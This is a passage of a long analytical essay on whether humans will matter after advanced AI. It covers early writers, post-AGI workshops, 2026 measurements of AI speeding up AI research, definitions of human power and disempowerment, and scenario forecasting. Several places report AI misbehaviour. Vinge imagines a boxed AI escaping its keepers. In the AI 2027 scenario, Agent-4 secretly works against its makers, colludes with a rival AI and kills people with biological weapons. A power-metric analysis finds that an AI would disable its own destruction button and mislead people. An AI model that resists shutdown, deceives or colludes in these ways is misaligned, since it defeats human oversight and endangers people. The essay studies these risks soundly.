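# Will human beings matter in the futures that advanced AI makes likely?

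## The question and its background

Whether human beings will matter in a world with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a question both about what will happen and about what would be good. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, addressed both after helping to run a workshop in July 2025 on life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. He wrote a month later, in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* (2025), that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He did not think humanity was obviously doomed, but the best plan available still seemed to him to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

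The word "plausible" concerns likelihood, while the phrase about human interests concerns value, and a person can take a position on one without taking a position on the other. It is easy to describe a world in which machines do the work and everyone is healthy, secure and free if you don't have to explain how it would come about or why it would last. Someone can also forecast in detail how machines will displace people and have no view on whether that is a loss, or even welcome it. Duvenaud wanted an account that addresses both likelihood and value, and he had not heard one.

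His remark is one organiser's judgement of a young field that he considered undeveloped. He regretted that he and his colleagues had not pressed the speakers for precise hypotheses about the future. Plausible good futures are therefore scarce partly because few futures of any kind have been described precisely. Their scarcity is weak evidence that no good path exists, and better evidence that nobody is following one. Duvenaud worried that the workshop would leave the opposite impression, that experts were "calmly handling the situation".

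The stopgap plan depends on two conditions that nobody has yet secured. First, people who ask an AI what to do need it to answer in their interest, and to keep doing so when they can no longer check its answers. Second, people who cannot earn a wage because machines do the work for less need to own something, and need courts and governments that will keep enforcing their claim to it.

### Terms

Writers use "AGI" in more than one sense. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* (2025) uses it for machines that can do essentially all economically important tasks. This standard is more demanding than one limited to intellectual work, since a system could reason as well as any lawyer and still be unable to repair a roof.

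Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a machine in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge (1993) quoted in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

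This loop is now called recursive self-improvement, though the term has become looser. Good had in mind machines that need no researcher, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. A coding assistant that saves a researcher an afternoon already meets that definition.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what the people it serves intend or value. An aligned system may still serve very few people, since it can faithfully carry out its owner's wishes at everyone else's expense. An existential risk is a danger that would either kill all human beings or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Extinction clearly qualifies, but a future in which people live comfortably and have no say in what happens to humanity is harder to classify.

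### Early statements

Long before today's AI systems existed, some technologists took seriously the possibility that humanity would be replaced. They disagreed more about whether this would be desirable than about what would happen.

In *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, forecast a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had usurped its place. He argued that human beings inherit both genes and a growing stock of knowledge, held in brains, libraries and computers, which machines were doing more and more to maintain. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture could pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would no longer be needed. He expected machines to become as complex as people within a century. He did not consider this a catastrophe. He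 wrote that what awaited was "not oblivion", and he urged people to help the process along. Even if this account of cultural evolution is right, it shows only that culture could continue without people, and gives people no reason to welcome that.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 date has not yet passed. He based the forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He granted that it would fail if single neurons computed far more than most researchers supposed, because hardware might then level off well short of the brain's computing power.

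Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the change or contain it. He argued that a law against building such machines would only ensure that somebody else built them first, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage. Locking the machine up would not work either, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have what it experiences as years to find "helpful advice" that set it free. Rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The arguments about laws and safety rules depend on competition between builders, and would be much weaker if the builders could reach an agreement that held.

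Vinge was less sure about the question of value. He thought human extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome, and he asked his audience to consider the different ways people treat animals. He took some comfort from a rule he attributed to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but admitted that he could hardly say what a superior would gain by following it. In the best case he could imagine, people would themselves become the superhuman minds, and those who preferred to stay as they were would be treated kindly. Even this troubled him. He argued that if minds can merge, copy themselves and grow without limit, the new era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame depends on persons being separate and fairly stable.

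In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and its chief scientist at the time, began from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy called Kaczynski's bombings murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning. The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and describes two possible futures. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions are too complex for people to make and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without people choosing to hand over power or machines seizing it. In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anybody else's work. The elite may exterminate everyone else, let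 their numbers dwindle, or keep them contented as people keep domestic animals.

Joy found support in a later book by Moravec, who argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would bid up the cost of matter, energy and space until human beings could not afford to live. Moravec thought that taxation and other government coercion could delay this, perhaps for a long while. The engineer Danny Hillis, whom Joy consulted, answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is a weak reply to Kaczynski's first branch, because that passage describes people getting used to gradual change.

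Much of Joy's essay concerns engineered organisms and self-copying nanomachines, and his fears about those have aged differently from his fears about AI. He wrote that humanity was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". For all these technologies, including AI, he proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the ones that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain knowledge. He cited the United States' unilateral abandonment of biological weapons as proof that a country could do this. He also saw that technologies with a large commercial market would be much harder to give up than weapons, and that checking compliance would take inspection on an unprecedented scale.

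### Workshops on life after AGI

Duvenaud's complaint in 2025 that there was "basically no plan or positive vision" is close to Joy's. By 2025, though, researchers had begun to meet regularly about the problem. Duvenaud organised the first workshop with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, according to *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* by Schaeffer (2025), who attended. It took place on 14 July 2025 alongside a large machine-learning conference. *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2025) describes the organisers' aim as working out how to safeguard human interests once AI surpasses human abilities, and which good equilibria are stable, "if any". An equilibrium here is an arrangement that lasts because nobody able to upset it has sufficient reason to, so a good outcome that the first ruthless competitor could overturn would not qualify.

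The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened the day by asking whether anyone can compete with beings that turn all resources into copies of themselves. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued from history that technological competition sometimes pushes states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell disagreed, presenting a game-theoretic model in which an arrangement that preserves citizens' welfare can hold if only two states compete, which is a narrow condition. Their exchange was short, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists running times under ten minutes for most talks other than the keynotes, which fits Duvenaud's description of the field as undeveloped.

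For the second workshop, in San Diego on 3 December 2025, the organisers assumed that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align it. Many discussions of AI risk stop at the second assumption because they treat a machine revolt as the thing to avoid. The organisers went on to ask what would keep a redistribution of economic power politically stable once machines can do the work, and how people could stay involved in government when the machine alternative is cheaper and better.

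A third meeting followed in Berkeley on 23 and 24 May 2026. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026), its organisers asked how political systems could adapt to a world in which humans are no longer necessary, and whether any equilibrium preserves human values that give no competitive advantage. The announced speakers included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whose title, "A typical, reasonably-good future", suggests the kind of account Duvenaud had found missing.

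Other groups took up the theme in 2026 with less gloom. The call for papers of the *Post-AGI Science and Society Workshop* (2026), in Rio de Janeiro, invited scientists to set aside whether AGI will come and ask which research would stay relevant after it. The programme for Foresight Institute's *After AGI* (2026), in Seoul, started from the hopes of the heads of the leading AI companies for a century of biological progress in a decade, shared prosperity and an end to disease. Duvenaud's remark can sound unfair to these positive visions, but they describe only what powerful AI could produce. A cure for every disease would be good for whoever received it, but promising one leaves open who that would be and whether they would have any say.

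By November 2026 the argument was also public. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* (2026) on a quarrel over whether the AI company Anthropic plans to hand power to its own systems.

### The state of AI in late 2026

The question became practical in 2026 because measurements from inside the AI companies showed AI contributing to its own development, which is where Good's loop would have to begin. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, AI systems that carry out a job over many steps, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The non-profit evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with internal data and staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at close to twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto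 freno a la IA* (2026). METR also concluded that most of the acceleration probably came from the use of AI. In separate work, METR tracks the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling about every four months and reached four hours early in 2026, even when measured on the basis that AI must succeed four times out of five.

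AI does less well on real work inside the companies than on METR's benchmark. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to estimate how long a task can be before AI's success rate on it falls below 80 per cent. His estimates were about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, the latter after an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. METR's benchmark uses tasks with results that a machine can check, and its times come from generally skilled programmers, while a specialist might be up to ten times as quick. These differences explain part of the gap between METR's figures and Naam's, but not all of it.

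His 16 minutes and OpenAI's 46 per cent are compatible, because an agent can finish nearly half of the long tasks yet be dependable only on very short ones. Somebody then has to check which of the long tasks it finished. Agents also have weak judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest capability results in November. Newsroom America reported that the tasks included designing new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

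The evidence for acceleration has gaps. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders must take the estimate largely on trust. Some of the earlier growth on the task-length chart also looks more impressive than it was. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three-minute tasks to thirty-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although each step multiplies the length by ten. This applies less to recent growth, since the newest models are past that easy stretch. OpenAI describes humans as still central to its research. METR saw no sign that anything would greatly slow progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though Infobae notes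 that the evaluators had little confidence in that conclusion.

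## What it means for human beings to matter

How AI affects whether people matter depends on what "matter" means. The word covers at least six conditions, and a person can meet some without meeting the others.

### Six senses

Survival means people exist. Whether they do is a question of fact, once someone has settled what counts as a human being. Welfare means people's lives go well, which is only partly a question of fact. Doctors and statisticians can measure hunger, illness and lifespan, but they can't determine by measurement whether a life of contented idleness is a good one. Someone who thinks pleasure is the only good will say it is, and someone who thinks a good life needs achievement will disagree.

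People are useful when others need what they do, which can be tested by asking what others would lose if those people stopped. This takes no moral judgement, since a jailer can be useful to a tyrant. Writers have usefulness in mind when they compare human workers with horses after the arrival of the engine. People have power when they can shape outcomes. Whether someone could have changed an outcome is also a factual question, though often a hard one, while whether they hold their power rightfully is a moral question.

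People have standing when others consider their interests for their own sake, even when nobody gains by doing so. Standing depends on how laws and powerful people treat someone. It differs from moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. Enslaved people had full moral status, but the law denied them standing. We can say that people have standing without making a moral judgement, though saying that they ought to have it requires one.

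Finally, people's values matter when those values shape the world. Historians can trace that influence without approving of it, but they need some judgement of their own to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes the person really cared about.

The table lists six familiar cases in which a person meets some of these conditions but not others. The pensioner, for example, is comfortable but has neither a job nor family duties. The shareholder lives on dividends and never votes at company meetings. The monarch signs whatever parliament passes, and the dead author left ideas that a country still lives by.

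| Case | Survival | Welfare | Usefulness | Power | Standing | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept pet | Yes | Yes | As company | No | Partly | No |
| Pensioner | Yes | Yes | Little | A vote and savings | Yes | Some |
| Passive shareholder | Yes | Yes | No | Held but unused | Yes | Little |
| Constitutional monarch | Yes | Yes | Ceremonial | Mostly formal | Yes | Little |
| Young child | Yes | Yes | No | Very little | Yes | Little so far |
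| Dead author | No | No | Past work only | No | Slight | Yes |

Some of these entries are open to argument. The pet has partial standing because its owner may love it for its own sake, yet can usually sell it. The company needs the shareholder's money, but anybody's money would do, so the shareholder as a person is not useful. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can harm the dead, and the dead author's slight standing consists of whatever respect the living show for a will or a reputation. The table gives the author influence through values but no power, because readers still follow the author's values but the author cannot correct a reader who misapplies them.

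Being needed does not guarantee being treated well. None of the six cases combines usefulness with misery, but forced labour does. Other people badly need the labourer's work, yet they give the labourer neither a good life nor any say.

All five living cases do well, but they all depend on others continuing to behave in a certain way. The pet needs its owner, the pensioner needs taxpayers, the shareholder needs courts, and the monarch needs a parliament that tolerates monarchy. The child needs parents, though only until it grows up. People who are comfortable today may not stay so if they can't object when the arrangement changes, as a pensioner can by voting against a cut and a pet cannot. Power is therefore useful even to someone who cares only about welfare.

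### Which human beings

Suppose a dozen people own the AI systems that do all the work. They pay everyone else a comfortable income, but nobody else has a vote, a share in the systems or a job that anyone needs done. Everyone survives and lives well in this future. Human beings have as much power as they ever had if it is enough that some of them shape events, but they have lost it if most people must have power.

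The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses the less demanding standard for part of his analysis in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (*Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025). He calls humanity "disenfranchised" to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. By this definition, rule by a single human dictator does not disenfranchise humanity, because a human is still deciding. The definition suits his subject, which is what AI systems might take from humans. But the dictator's subjects would still have little influence, and Bales recognises elsewhere in the paper that a group of people could use AI to disempower everyone else.

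A similar disagreement arose over *Gradual disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. One commenter accepted that the dynamics it describes could concentrate power to a frightening degree, but expected that power to go to some humans or to plainly misaligned AI, and thought complete human disempowerment less likely. People outside the winning group might find daily life much the same under a few human owners as under machines. Their long-run prospects could still differ, because human owners would probably share some of their values and might have relatives and friends among them.

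Requiring that every person have power would be too demanding, since young children have almost none in any society. Requiring that every person have standing is much more common, and declarations of human rights do so. Whether every person must matter, or only humanity as a whole, therefore depends partly on the sense of mattering. Survival of the species concerns humanity as a whole, but welfare concerns each person, since one person's good life does nothing for another who is suffering.

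Another difficulty is deciding whether our descendants would count as human. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines human extinction strictly, as having no living members of *Homo sapiens*. By that test, Vinge's best case, in which people turn themselves into superhuman minds, could qualify as extinction even if nobody had died against their will. The paper notes that some studies of the long-term future include civilisations carried on by human descendants or other successors, and that anyone who wants to count these as a human future must first define continuity. Continuity could mean shared memories, unbroken ancestry or shared values, and these can conflict. For example, a machine trained on human literature might share more of our values than a biological descendant with redesigned genes and upbringing.

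In the future run by a dozen owners, the owners could alter themselves until they have little in common with the people they support. It would then be doubtful whether any human beings were in charge.

### Potential and disempowerment

The best-known definitions in this field concern humanity's prospects and don't specify how people fare in the meantime. Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Bales quotes from *Superintelligence* (2014), covers extinction and other events that "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life "for future desirable development". According to Sienicki and Sienicki, Toby Ord likewise treats extinction as one of a larger set of threats to humanity's long-term future in *The Precipice* (2020).

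Potential depends on what could still happen, so a century in which billions of people lived in misery would leave it intact if their descendants could recover. The word "desirable" also calls for a moral judgement, so two people who agree on every fact about a future can disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's wording does not require human beings at all. If machines descended from human technology built something desirable, intelligent life from Earth would have fulfilled its potential, whatever had happened to human beings. Ord's reference to humanity seems to tie the future more closely to people, but it brings back the question of which descendants count.

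Bales uses narrower concepts. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not do, from power-to, the capacity to do a broad range of things. He also describes three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems would dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, and would incapacitate people by undermining their ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, relationships and meaning. The third kind, disenfranchisement, is the loss of humanity's influence over civilisation, as described above.

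AI systems could become more powerful without making people less so. Nobody can dominate without someone else being dominated, but one party can gain power without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gains wealth and the power to do more with it, and the patients gain power too. To show that powerful AI would make people powerless, an argument therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the systems would take resources people need or would use their abilities to control people.

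Bales also tests disenfranchisement by imagining that people keep control of most of Earth while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Human society flourishes and governs itself, but Bales still considers humanity largely disenfranchised because it has no say in the broadest course of civilisation. He leaves partly open whether this counts as disempowerment, since he thinks the answer depends on whether the arrangement would be bad. So even a definition of power can rest on a moral judgement, as does the word "illegitimate" in his account of domination.

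This scheme does not treat usefulness as a separate category. Bales mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is undesirable, and points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. On his definition, AI systems that steered civilisation by changing what people want would not be disenfranchising anyone, although he thinks the case raises similar issues. People would still make the decisions, but it would be doubtful whether the values behind them were their own.

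### Agency on a scale from 0 to 1

Sienicki and Sienicki treat survival, civilisation and agency as separate dimensions of a future. They write the effective agency of humanity at time *t* as

$$0 \le H_{\text{agency}}(t) \le 1$$

On this scale, 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong human influence. Meaningful agency here means that people can in practice, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every machine. For example, a passenger who cannot fly an aircraft still has agency in this sense if voters can change the rules for airlines.

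They pair this with a probability:

$$Q_{\text{agency}} = \Pr(\text{people keep or regain meaningful agency} \mid F)$$

*F* is the AI-related process whose danger someone is assessing, Pr means probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". One of *H* and *Q* can be high while the other is low. If a country hands its government to an AI system for a month and has a reliable way of taking it back, *H* could be low for that month and *Q* high. A prosperous country that still makes its own decisions, but is dismantling the institutions it would need to reverse course, could have a high *H* and a low *Q*.

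The paper acknowledges how little the scale measures. It has no agreed units and no threshold below which people count as disempowered, so a score of 0.6 would mean nothing until someone specified how to calculate it. The scale also doesn't specify how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. In the future with a dozen owners, an assessor could put *H* near 1 by considering only whether humans were in charge, or near 0 by considering ordinary people. The scale is mainly useful as a reminder to distinguish present influence from the chance of losing it permanently.

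### Power as the ability to attain many goals

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, define human power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. They define it this way so that an AI system can pursue human power as its objective without having to know what anybody actually wants. A computer could calculate this kind of power, at least in a simple model.

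Their model contains an AI system, a set of people and a set of possible states of the world. A goal is simply a collection of states in which the person would have what they wanted. For a person *h*, a goal *g* and a current state *s*, the capability to attain the goal is

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ belongs to } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and outside } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\,C_h^g(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

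The symbol *s′* is the next state. 𝔼 is the average over possible next states, weighted by probability, when this person pursues *g*, other people act as the model predicts and the AI follows its own policy. The discount factor γ*ₕ* lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant goals count for less. If it is 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps scores 0.81.

A person's individual power adds up these scores:

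$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Σ*g* means a sum over all of the person's possible goals, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so the result is in bits. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has three bits of power. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With that value, and ignoring delay, two certain goals give one bit. Four goals with an even chance each give zero bits, because one half squared is a quarter, four quarters sum to one, and the logarithm of one is zero. The logarithm also lets power in independent areas of life be added. Eight choices of job and four choices of home make 32 combinations, or five bits, with three from the job and two from the home.

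The individual figures then go into a total for everyone at a given moment:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

This sum runs over all people *h*, and ξ, a positive number, sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. With ξ at 1, two people with five bits each give a total of 4. If one has ten bits and the other none, the total is almost exactly 0. The measure was deliberately designed so that the total rises when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one. Adding an all-powerful person leaves the total unchanged, so that one such person cannot make humanity as a whole look more powerful.

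Last comes the long-term measure that the AI would try to raise. Its first ingredient is the shortage of power, *D*, along one possible course of events:

$$D=\sum_{k=0,1,2,\dots} 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}\,\gamma_r^{k}$$

The long-term measure is then

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\,\mathbb{E}\,[D^{\rho}]$$

Here *t* is the present, *k* counts the steps from the present, and *s* with a subscript is the state at the time the subscript gives. The less power people have along the way, the larger *D* is and the lower *L* is. The average 𝔼 is now over all possible courses of events. The factor γ*ᵣ*, between 0 and 1, is the AI's own discount factor for later times. The positive numbers η and ρ set the penalties for an uneven spread of power over time and for uncertainty about how events will turn out, respectively.

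This is far more exact than a score between 0 and 1, and it directly accounts for how power is distributed. Suppose a society has a thousand people with ten bits of power each. When ξ is 1, their total is close to 0. If a dozen of them acquire unlimited power and the other 988 fall to one bit each, the total drops to about −8.9, and no gain by the dozen can raise it.

But the verdict depends on whether the 988 really fall to one bit. The formula for individual power gives every goal the same weight, so someone who can choose among a thousand holidays but cannot change any law has about ten bits, the same as before. A comfortable population with no political influence could therefore score as well as a free one if the modeller lists enough private pleasures among the goals. To avoid this, the modeller would have to decide that some goals matter more than others, which is the kind of judgement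 Heitzig and Potham hoped to do without.

People also score on this measure for outcomes they did nothing to bring about. Capability depends only on how likely a goal is to come true when the person pursues it, so a goal that would have come true anyway counts in full. Help from the AI counts too, since the calculation assumes the AI will keep to its policy. A person who depends entirely on a helpful AI can therefore score very highly. Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could discourage such dependence by including in the calculation a small chance that the AI will start acting at random or against people's power.

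The total does not include the AI's own power. In Bales's case of Earth and the galaxy, machines could take over the Milky Way without changing the total, provided that people could still do as much as before. The authors acknowledge that a system raising human power might gain more power for itself along the way, for example from research findings that only it could understand, and they consider it debatable whether that is a problem.

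Their analysis of simplified situations found behaviour that many people would not call empowering. Under most settings of one model, the AI would leave its pause button working unless pauses seemed too likely or too disruptive, but would disable the button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently end its help. They also think the system might mislead people about one another's behaviour where accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. Both results make sense if power is the number of goals people can reach, but much less sense if power includes the right to refuse help, or if standing includes a claim to the truth.

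Adding a person with finite power also lowers the total, *P*, because each person adds a positive term to the sum. Two people with one bit of power each have a total of 0, while four such people have a total of −1, although nobody is worse off. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties over population size and over who counts as human, and leave both unresolved. They have derived their proposal from explicit requirements and worked through small examples, but have not yet tried it on real people or in a large simulation.

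### Whether anyone is in control now

The claim that people could lose power to AI assumes that they have some now. David Manheim questioned this assumption in a comment on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* by GideonF (2025), a LessWrong post. He suggested that full control would mean that whatever humanity unanimously chose would happen. People already lack much weaker forms of control. If most citizens of a liberal democracy wanted a particular company to switch off a data centre and stop running an AI model, they could not reliably make it happen, because legal protections and procedures stand in the way. Even a large majority probably could not do it quickly. Manheim argued that critics could reasonably reply to warnings about disempowerment that companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and that AI has had little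 to do with either.

Another commenter was more hopeful about what large majorities can do. If enough voters cared, the commenter argued, their representatives would have reason to pass a law, and laws can do a great deal. The commenter added that when a large majority still fails, it is usually because it doesn't include the powerful. In that case, power is badly distributed among human beings, but humanity as a whole still has it. Manheim replied that most people would still have lost control.

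*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) offers a way to accept Manheim's facts and still speak of a loss of control. Humanity has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed mechanism for steering itself. Its goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions interacting through culture and markets. Humanity's control is therefore a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. People can lose that capacity through many separate decisions to delegate, each of which may be sensible.

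It is unclear how humanity can have the capacity to set goals, as this definition requires, if nobody sets them. The most natural solution is to ask whether the world would change if people's wishes changed. No central authority ordered the worldwide abolition of slavery, but as enough people stopped tolerating it, one country after another made it illegal. Markets, armies and ministries have so far consisted of human beings, so a widespread change of mind has tended to change what those institutions do, though slowly and unevenly. In this sense, humans have collectively been the dominant actors on Earth without anyone being in charge. If machines did the work of those institutions and took their direction from something other than people, a change in people's wishes might not change what the institutions do.

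That answers the claim that there is nothing to lose, but some people may not have much to lose. A person under a dictatorship already has little influence on government, so rule by machines might take less from them than from a voter in a democracy. They would still lose something. Soldiers and taxpayers can sometimes force a ruler who needs them to give way, and they would lose that power if machines did the fighting and produced the wealth.

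## Possible, plausible and probable futures

Someone who warns that people will lose power to AI may mean that it could happen, that it probably will, or that it will unless somebody acts. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for another.

### Grades of likelihood

A future is possible if nothing we know rules it out, which excludes very little. The online catalogue *60+ Possible Futures* includes one in which all computers melt just before AGI arrives, as a warning from aliens. Its compiler offered to add any scenario that seemed to have at least a 0.01 per cent chance. Sixty scenarios at that minimum would have a combined probability of only 0.6 per cent.

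A plausible future is one that somebody can explain step by step without assuming anything we have good reason to doubt. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, contains five scenarios with two endings each. CFG sorted them by whether AI speeds up its own development quickly or gradually, and by whether one developer or many control the technology. It chose them for plausibility and variety, so that officials could test policies against very different conditions, and giving each ending a tenth of the probability would be a mistake. New evidence can also make a scenario less plausible. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, progress has largely stalled by late 2026 because developers are short of data and money. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic in October 2026 counts strongly against a stall that year, though one could still come later.

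A future is probable if it is more likely than not. Forecasters also talk of the "most likely" future, meaning the one with the highest probability on some list. If the list is long, that probability may be only 10 per cent.

Conditional claims are about how likely one thing is if another happens. The forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold superintelligence back until 2040. According to a forum post by Rodriguez and Cox, the group gives something like this plan a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, sees about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. On these estimates, the chance that the plan happens and then ends in catastrophe is at most about 3 per cent. The overall danger depends mainly on what happens without the plan, so this figure does not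 measure it.

In the same scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the governments had done nothing. This is a claim about the default path, where present incentives continue and nobody makes a special effort to change them. It can be true even if the outcome is improbable, because people may well react. Similarly, a doctor can say that an infection will kill a patient if untreated without predicting that the patient will die.

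Most entries in *60+ Possible Futures* are end states. In "Human retirement", for example, AGI does all the economic work, distributes the goods fairly and leaves people to a life of leisure. The entry doesn't explain how the distribution became fair. One commenter called the entries stable scenarios and "stereotypes of sorts", and imagined a messier mixture with regulatory struggles, setbacks and some people left behind. Such a course of events could pass through several of the catalogue's end states without settling in any. Duvenaud was looking for a course of events that ends well.

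### What detail does to a scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a course of events from the unreliable AI assistants of 2025 to a world that machines run. It is based on extrapolated trends, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research. By autumn 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against the company, and staff have found signs of this but no proof. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee that oversees OpenBrain continues because it fears a Chinese rival, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, OpenBrain builds safer systems, and people survive.

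Suppose the race ending needs five steps. AI takes over AI research, the resulting system has goals its makers didn't intend, the evidence of this stays inconclusive, the committee presses on, and the American and Chinese systems strike a secret deal against their owners. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

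$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

If a story has five steps and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has only about a one-in-three chance. At 90 per cent a step, the chance rises to 59 per cent, and at 70 per cent it falls to 17 per cent. Small disagreements about each step therefore lead to large disagreements about the outcome.

Readers tend to find a story more probable as it gains detail, because each detail makes it easier to picture. In the race ending, the AI releases biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. That is more vivid than "AI kills humanity", but it can't be more probable, since every future in which it happens is also one in which AI kills humanity. Judging the detailed version more probable is an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

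Critics of detailed scenarios can make the reverse mistake and dismiss an outcome because one route to it is improbable. The outcome may still be probable if many other routes lead to it. If ten mutually exclusive scenarios each have a 3 per cent chance and all end the same way, together they give that ending a 30 per cent chance. A reader who rejects the secret deal or the chemical spray has ruled out one route to human defeat but still has to consider the others.

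Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing in detail exposes questions they would otherwise miss and lets others judge later who was right. Some of their predictions can already be compared with evidence. Their scenario has AI making OpenBrain's algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026 and about twice as fast by around the end of the year. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was also close to a doubling, although it measured something different and had a wide range. This gives some support to the early part of the scenario but very little to the later part, which Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves consider much less grounded.

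Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in their notes that the date in the scenario's title is roughly their mode, the single most likely year, and that their medians were later. Someone might give AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 in 2028, 12 in 2029 and 10 in 2030, with smaller chances for each later year. Their mode would be 2027, but their median, the year by which arrival becomes as likely as not, would be 2030. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), noted that almost nobody associated with the scenario seemed to expect events to move as fast as it depicts.

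In both the race and slowdown endings of *AI 2027*, ordinary people live much the same way until 2029. By then they have a basic income and new cures for diseases, and poverty is over. In the race ending, leaders still appear to lead, but no human being has real power any more, and in mid-2030 the AI kills people because they are in its way. In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider it plausible that this committee gives up its power and also plausible that it keeps it for good, so even in the more hopeful ending, where people survive and live well, most of them may have no power.

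Kokotajlo and Lifland found the hopeful ending harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* called the race ending the only realistic one, since the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Both judgements assume the scenario's premises, including that an AI is already working against its makers by 2027. Someone who doubts that premise has no reason to think good endings are so hard to reach.

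### One forecast with two answers

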